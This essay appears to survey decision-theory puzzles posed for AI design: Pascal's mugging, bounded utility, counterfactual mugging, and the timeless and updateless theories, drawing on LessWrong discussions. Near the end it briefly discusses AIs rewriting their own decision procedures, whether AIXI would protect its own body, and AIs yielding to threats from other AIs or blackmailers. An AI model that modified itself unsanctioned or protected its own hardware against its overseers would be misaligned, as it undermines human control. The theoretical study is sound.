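The number 3^^^^3 comes from Yudkowsky's puzzle, Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. You think he is almost certainly lying, but 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write, so the threat has a fairly short description, and a simplicity prior can't make it improbable enough to offset the number of deaths. If the description takes 1,000 bits, the probability is about 1 in 10^301, and 3^^^^3 is so large that dividing it by 10^301 makes no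 noticeable difference. If every death counts equally, maximising expected utility means giving the money to him and to anyone else with a similar story.

Freeman instead objected that an AI with unbounded utility must allow for utilities of about 3^^^^3 that, unlike 3^^^^3 itself, have no short description, and that there isn't enough matter to represent them. Counting the possible descriptions supports him. There are fewer than 2^*k* strings shorter than *k* bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the numbers up to 2^*n* can have a description more than 10 bits shorter than *n*. For numbers up to 3^^^^3, *n* is far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

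But an AI may never need to write those numbers down. "Each life saved adds one" is a short rule with no upper limit, and to choose between two plans the AI only needs to know which is better. It can often work that out from estimates or formulas, just as a person can see that 3^^^^3 + 1 is more than 3^^^^3 without writing out either number. Freeman showed that a finite machine can't store every possible utility exactly, which is a weaker objection to unbounded utility than Pascal's mugging.

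The mathematician Peter de Blanc found a more serious difficulty about eighteen months after Yudkowsky's post. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009), he considered an agent that interacts repeatedly with its environment and gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about it. Under some assumptions, one of which he thought might not be plausible, he proved that if the agent's utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of any policy is undefined. For example, suppose the *n*th hypothesis has probability 2^(−*n*) and a payoff of 4^*n* when *n* is even and −4^*n* when *n* is odd. The terms of the expected utility sum are then −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on. The running total swings ever more widely without approaching any value, so the agent can't rank its options by expected utility.

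Capping utility ensures that the sum always has a value and greatly weakens the mugger's threat. If the worst outcome is 1,023 units below the best, the threat reduces expected utility by at most 1,023 units divided by 10^301. But if five dollars is too little to change a whole-number utility, the AI loses no utility by paying and will pay to avoid even the tiniest risk. The scale must therefore be fine enough to register five dollars, and Freeman's code lets the user make it finer by setting the number of bits in a utility.

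### Yudkowsky's case for unbounded utility

Yudkowsky knew of these difficulties and still rejected a cap on utility. When a commenter on his post about discount rates said that some sort of bounded utility function was necessary, he called the proposal "a grave sin". He argued that people whose own utility functions are unbounded must not build an AI with a bounded one, because that could cause infinite damage, and should instead work out how to handle unbounded utilities. He thought reducing infinite potential to finite potential was among the worst ways to destroy human possibility "in search of cheap math".

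His argument depends on a human having an unbounded utility function, and another reader asked why he assumed that any human does. Freeman's reason for thinking the function is bounded was that people have heads of limited size and don't use higher mathematics to represent their desires. He concluded that bounding the function doesn't limit our ability to describe human desire.

The brain's finite size doesn't show that human utilities are bounded, because a short rule can cover cases of any size. LessWrong readers later discussed a better test, a choice between the certain death of *n* people and a gamble with a 99.999% chance that 2*n* die and a 0.001% chance that nobody does. Most people would presumably choose the *n* deaths, however large *n* is. Someone who always does so must regard 2*n* deaths as at least 1.00001 times as bad as *n* deaths, so with repeated doubling the badness grows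 without limit. If badness is capped, the gamble looks better once *n* is large enough, even though it almost certainly kills twice as many people.

So Yudkowsky's "if" may well hold for people who would stand by that preference at every scale. Freeman's AI would have much more trouble discovering this, because it learns from behaviour and nobody has ever had to choose between such numbers of deaths. A utility function with a high enough cap fits everything people have done. Freeman's claim is sound as a description of behaviour, but it doesn't cover someone who has considered the gamble and rejects it for every *n*.

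### Heaven, Hell and apples

The cap also protected Freeman's proposal against Pascal's wager. Peter quotes Freeman's concern in the paper that the result is hard to foresee once Heaven and Hell "enter into a decision about buying apples". If Heaven has infinite value, it determines the decision whenever buying an apple changes anyone's chance of getting there, however slightly. With a cap of 1023 and an apple worth one unit, Heaven outweighs the apple only if the purchase changes that chance by about one in a thousand or more.

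Peter didn't accept that an unpredictable outcome would be a fault in the AI. People have a poor record of reasoning about very small probabilities and about things that are hard to observe, such as Heaven. He thought that if a rational AI could infer most of what people want from their behavior, humans were more likely than the AI to misjudge Pascal's wager.

He may be right about people, but his reply assumes that the wager has a correct evaluation for the AI to find. If Heaven is infinitely good, and buying the apple and not buying it each leave some chance of Heaven, then both have infinite expected utility and the usual calculation can't rank them. If each also carries some chance of an infinitely bad Hell, both expected utilities are undefined. A more rational AI would have the same problem, so Freeman had good reason to cap the utilities.

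## Counterfactual mugging and the timeless and updateless theories

Capping utility protects an agent from Pascal's mugging, but not from counterfactual mugging, which involves ordinary sums of money. Vladimir Nesov (2009) introduced the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, which never lies, tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails.

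| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is clearly the better policy. Afterwards, you know the coin landed tails, so paying loses you $100 and gains you nothing. Nesov specified the problem to exclude the easy reasons for paying. You learn about the game and the result at the same time, so you can't sign a contract beforehand that would force you to pay. You will never meet Omega again. The coin is also deterministic, so you can't justify paying on the grounds that half of your counterparts in parallel worlds are collecting the money.

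In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers leave richer than two-boxers, which fits Yudkowsky's slogan about winning. In counterfactual mugging, the people Omega asks for $100 leave richer if they refuse. Nesov later explained that he had designed the problem to show a case where ignoring an observation works well but sounds like the opposite of playing to win. Gary Drescher had described a similar case in his 2006 book *Good and Real*, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player finds the large box empty. Drescher argued that it is still rational to give up the $1,000.

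### Timeless decision theory

Timeless decision theory is Yudkowsky's rule that you should choose as though you controlled the output of the computation you are running, wherever it runs. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, illustrated the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. If you see 56,088 on the first display, you know what the second one shows, although neither calculator affects the other. Even if you had known the exact physical state of both machines beforehand, you could still have been unsure of the answer. Yudkowsky concluded that a diagram of causes needs an extra node for the result of the calculation, with arrows to both displays.

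In Newcomb's problem, the extra node is the result of your decision process. Your act and Omega's prediction both depend on it. A timeless agent follows the arrows from this node and finds that setting it to "one box" would yield $1,000,000, while setting it to "two boxes" would yield $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box even if it is convinced that Omega just predicted well, which is the case Freeman's argument does not cover.

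The rule doesn't treat every correlation this way. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagined a gene that causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of gum-chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't chew. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum lowers the death rate in both groups, but it is also evidence of having the gene, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend abstaining. A timeless agent chews gum because its decision process has no influence on which genes it has.

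Timeless decision theory fails on counterfactual mugging because a timeless agent still updates on what it sees. Once it knows that the coin landed tails, it assigns zero probability to the case in which it would receive $10,000. In July 2009, a month before he published his summary, Yudkowsky admitted that he had no general theory under which an agent pays the mugger. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* calls the timeless answer undefined, and adds that Yudkowsky argued for paying if the problem keeps recurring. A causal theorist would also pay then, since paying now improves the chance of receiving $10,000 in the next round.

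### Wei Dai's updateless rule

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, published a rule that does pay, six days before Yudkowsky's summary. He asked what an AI's decision algorithm should be, and described it roughly as follows:

1. The algorithm receives an input, which contains all the AI's memories and sensory data, and has to return an output.
2. It considers programs that might describe the world, and looks for the places where they run the algorithm itself, or anything logically equivalent, on that input.
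3. For each possible output, it works out how those programs would run.
4. It returns the output with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities it started with.

The AI never sets a program's probability to zero because of an observation. To model the mugging, Wei Dai wrote a short program that gives the AI $100 and then plays out one result of the coin toss. If the AI pays, it ends with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way, so paying is better by an average of $4,950, the figure Nesov gave.

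Being a payer can be the better policy even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. Let *a* be the probability that Omega predicts payment if the AI is a payer, and *b* the probability that it predicts payment if the AI is a refuser. Being a payer gains an expected 0.5 × (*a* − *b*) × $10,000 and costs an expected 0.5 × $100, so it is better than being a refuser whenever *a* − *b* exceeds 0.01.

An updateless agent still learns from evidence. In another of Wei Dai's examples, an AI draws from an urn of five red and five white balls and states the probability of red before each draw. The best policy is to say 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, which matches Bayes' rule. What the AI says after a red ball doesn't affect its score in the cases where the first ball was white, so it can ignore those cases. In the mugging, an agent can't ignore heads, because what it does after tails determines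 what it receives after heads. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post from 2010, makes the same point, that the decision affects both universes and they have equal weight.

Wei Dai revised the rule in February 2010. The first version chose an output for one input at a time, whereas the revised version chooses a complete policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, stated it formally. For every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

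EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

where *E* is a possible history of the world programs, *U*(*E*) is its utility, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is its probability if the agent follows *f*. The agent finds the best mapping before it has received any input, and afterwards only looks up what to do. This helps copies to coordinate. If two copies see different numbers and win only by choosing different boxes, they can both follow a policy that assigns a different box to each number.

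Yudkowsky congratulated Wei Dai on possibly solving one of his open problems, and Wei Dai credited Nesov with the idea of not updating. But Yudkowsky found the consequences startling. Suppose that after a coin lands tails you wake in a red room, while after heads one copy of you wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies (10 to the power 10^100) wake in green ones. An updateless agent that sees red still acts as if the chance of tails were 50%, even though seeing red seems to make tails almost certain, because nearly every copy sees green after heads.

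The rule is also incomplete. Wei Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that gives the AI the probability that each output will lead to each result, but he did not specify how to build it. He also did not know how to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

### Does the other side of the coin still count?

Critics of paying object that the average of $4,950 includes $10,000 that you now know you will never get. One LessWrong critic contrasted this with Newcomb's problem, where people who act as though they had committed to taking one box discover that they were the sort of person Omega rewards. In counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed tails, you would rather discover that you had made no commitment. The critic also asked whether you would let Omega cut off your hand after tails because it would have saved your life after heads.

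A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* answered by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000 if it hadn't foreseen that you would refuse to pay after tails. You would then wish you were a payer, but you can't be one unless you pay after tails. A later defender of paying turned this into a test for decision theories. You choose a way of making decisions before you know how future coins will land, so you should choose one that pays. Causal and evidential theorists would want their future selves to pay, but those future selves would refuse.

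The critic accepted this for future muggings but asked about the one that has already happened. The defender granted that refusing a single mugging could be reasonable, as long as the agent eventually learned to pay. That is a large concession, because Nesov's problem is about a single mugging that nobody foresaw. The argument gives you a good reason to become someone who pays today, but no reason to hand over $100 if you first consider the matter after the coin has landed tails and care only about what actually happens.

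Another reader proposed a symmetric version. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Payers always gain $9,900, and refusers get nothing. This is a good argument against ignoring the other outcome altogether, but payers in this version actually receive the money. In Nesov's version they get nothing, so someone could consistently pay in the symmetric game and refuse in the original.

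If Omega predicts by running a detailed simulation, you might be the simulation. Your decision to pay would then cause the real you to receive $10,000, so even a causal theorist would pay if they thought this likely enough and cared about the real person. But this argument depends on how Omega predicts, which Nesov left open.

The commenter Caspian invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If a fraction *p* of encounters are with No-mega and the rest with Omega, payers average (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusers average *p* × $10,000. Paying is the better policy if *p* is below about 33%. As with Upsilon in Newcomb's problem, other readers replied that No-mega isn't part of the puzzle. But an updateless agent has to use its starting probabilities, so it can't dismiss No-mega merely because it has met Omega.

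### Paying as a commitment

A recent proposal renames this family of ideas "commitment theory" and avoids claiming that paying is rational at the moment of payment. On this view, decision theory is about which acts are rational, while commitment theory is about how to bind your future self, even to acts that will be irrational when the time comes. You make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to.

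The proposal's hardest case is a version of a thought experiment by the philosopher William MacAskill. You see a live bomb in the left box, and taking the right box means a few hours of cleaning. Omega put the bomb there because it predicted that you would take the right box when you saw it, and it makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory, a later relative of the timeless and updateless theories, tells you to take the left box and burn to death. In advance, a one in a trillion trillion chance of death may well seem better than certain cleaning, but most people find the advice absurd once the bomb is in view. A person who has made the general commitment would take the left box out of loyalty to an earlier self, much as people keep promises that have become hard to keep.

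This makes the behaviour easier to understand without claiming that a choice changes the past. But it doesn't entirely replace the older theories. If Omega made its prediction yesterday, committing today can't cause a favourable prediction, so you need a timeless or updateless argument to justify the commitment. The reply in the proposal is that hardly anyone has had such a predictor study them in enough detail for this to matter.

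### Why AI designers cared

That answer is less reassuring for software. The commenter cousin_it said he usually asked which decision theory people would want in an AI that others might copy or whose source code they might inspect. An exact copy gives the same output on the same input, so the AI's designers can't treat each decision as isolated.

According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference entry, counterfactual mugging is important for safety because an AI might change its own decision theory. Causal and evidential agents would agree to Omega's deal beforehand but refuse it afterwards, so they have an incentive to rewrite themselves, which is risky. Yudkowsky had noted in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that an AI may expect problems of this kind without knowing their exact form, and would then need a disposition that does well on them in general.

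Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that a causal agent that could rewrite itself would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. He later explained that this imitation is limited because a causal agent judges a rewrite only by its causal effects. If it rewrites itself at noon, it will take one box when Omega examines it that afternoon, but two boxes if Omega examined it that morning.

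Timeless agents can have reasons to rewrite themselves too. A commenter under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a game in which you submit an AI to play against Omega's timeless AIs, which can't change their own code. Two players who cooperate get 5 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Each of Omega's AIs thinks it equally likely that its opponent is yours or another timeless one. A causal AI will defect, so if you submit one, the timeless AIs expect 2.5 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. They therefore cooperate, and your AI gets 6. A timeless AI would have got 5. Yudkowsky replied that his claim covered only problems where the payoff depends on the decision and not on the algorithm that produced it. This is consistent with what he had written, but an AI that meets other AIs can't count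 on facing only such problems.

### An exchange with a commenter called Tim

Freeman probably discussed these theories with Wei Dai. They don't come up in the comments on the Tim_Freeman profile, but in a LessWrong thread from after August 2009 about whether causal agents would rewrite themselves, Wei Dai argued with someone he called Tim. This was probably Freeman, because he mentioned "an AI designed by Tim Freeman" alongside one designed by Wei Dai and said he had been working on a design similar to AIXI. He also referred to Tim Tyler, another commenter, as someone else.

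Wei Dai warned that an alien AI could commit itself to starting a war with any AI descended from a causal one that didn't surrender 99% of its resources. Tim asked why the same threat wouldn't work against an updateless AI, or one of Freeman's. Wei Dai replied that the alien would first predict how its target would respond. A causal AI takes the threat as given and surrenders, so the alien gains by threatening it. An updateless AI takes into account that its response affects the alien's prediction, so it might refuse, and the alien might then have no reason to threaten it. Wei Dai was unsure of this because the updateless theory wasn't fully specified.

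Tim called this plausible and said he would have to work through some examples. He also asked how one AI could prove to another what code it was running. He could think of only one method, which was for the target to lend the alien a secure recording device, but a causal AI could rewrite itself before handing the device over. Wei Dai suggested that a powerful enough AI might work out the other's code by simulating the universe, which is much more speculative.

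Tim had assumed that AIXI implemented causal decision theory, and Wei Dai agreed that it might. They disagreed about whether AIXI would protect its own body. Tim thought that with enough evidence about physics, AIXI would conclude that its outputs came from a machine in the world. Wei Dai answered that if a hypothesis already computes AIXI's outputs, every action has the same expected utility under that hypothesis, so the hypothesis can't influence the choice. This is a strong reply, because an agent that believes physics produces its decisions still needs a way to work out what would happen if it decided differently. The timeless and updateless theories are attempts to provide one.

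### Freeman's procedure compared

Freeman described his procedure almost two years before Wei Dai and Yudkowsky published theirs. The comparison below is based on his description, and he is not known to have made the comparison himself.

| | Freeman's procedure | Timeless theory | Updateless theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent update on observations? | Yes, it favours explanations that fit people's behaviour | Yes | No, but its policy can give different responses to different observations |
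| What counts as an effect of its choice? | The situations its plan would bring about | Whatever depends on the output of its computation | The same, including in cases its observations have ruled out |
| Does it allow for agents that predict it? | Partly, by modelling what people expect it to do | Yes, if their predictions depend on that computation | Yes, on the same condition |

Suppose Freeman's AI is looking after a woman's money when Omega asks for $100. The AI refuses because it has seen tails and so gives heads no weight. The extra weight it gives to harm doesn't explain the refusal. If a dollar always counts as one unit and losses count ten times as much as gains, a policy of paying still has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 4,500 units before the toss, so an updateless version of the AI would pay.

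The AI models people who anticipate what it will do, as in Wei Dai's example of the apple, but it treats their expectations as facts about them. This works for a man who has already spoken, but badly for a blackmailer who has read the AI's code and will make a threat only if he foresees that the AI will give in. If he threatens to make someone lose 500 units unless the AI takes 100 from someone else and gives them to him, the AI compares a weighted loss of 5,000 with one of 1,000 and gives him the 100 units. He makes the threat because he foresees this.

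The way the AI chooses plans causes this problem, and a designer could change that while keeping Freeman's method of inferring what people want. As in the urn example, an updateless policy can respond to evidence about people as fully as an ordinary one. The designer would still need the "mathematical intuition" missing from Wei Dai's theory to estimate how the blackmailer's prediction depends on the AI's policy.
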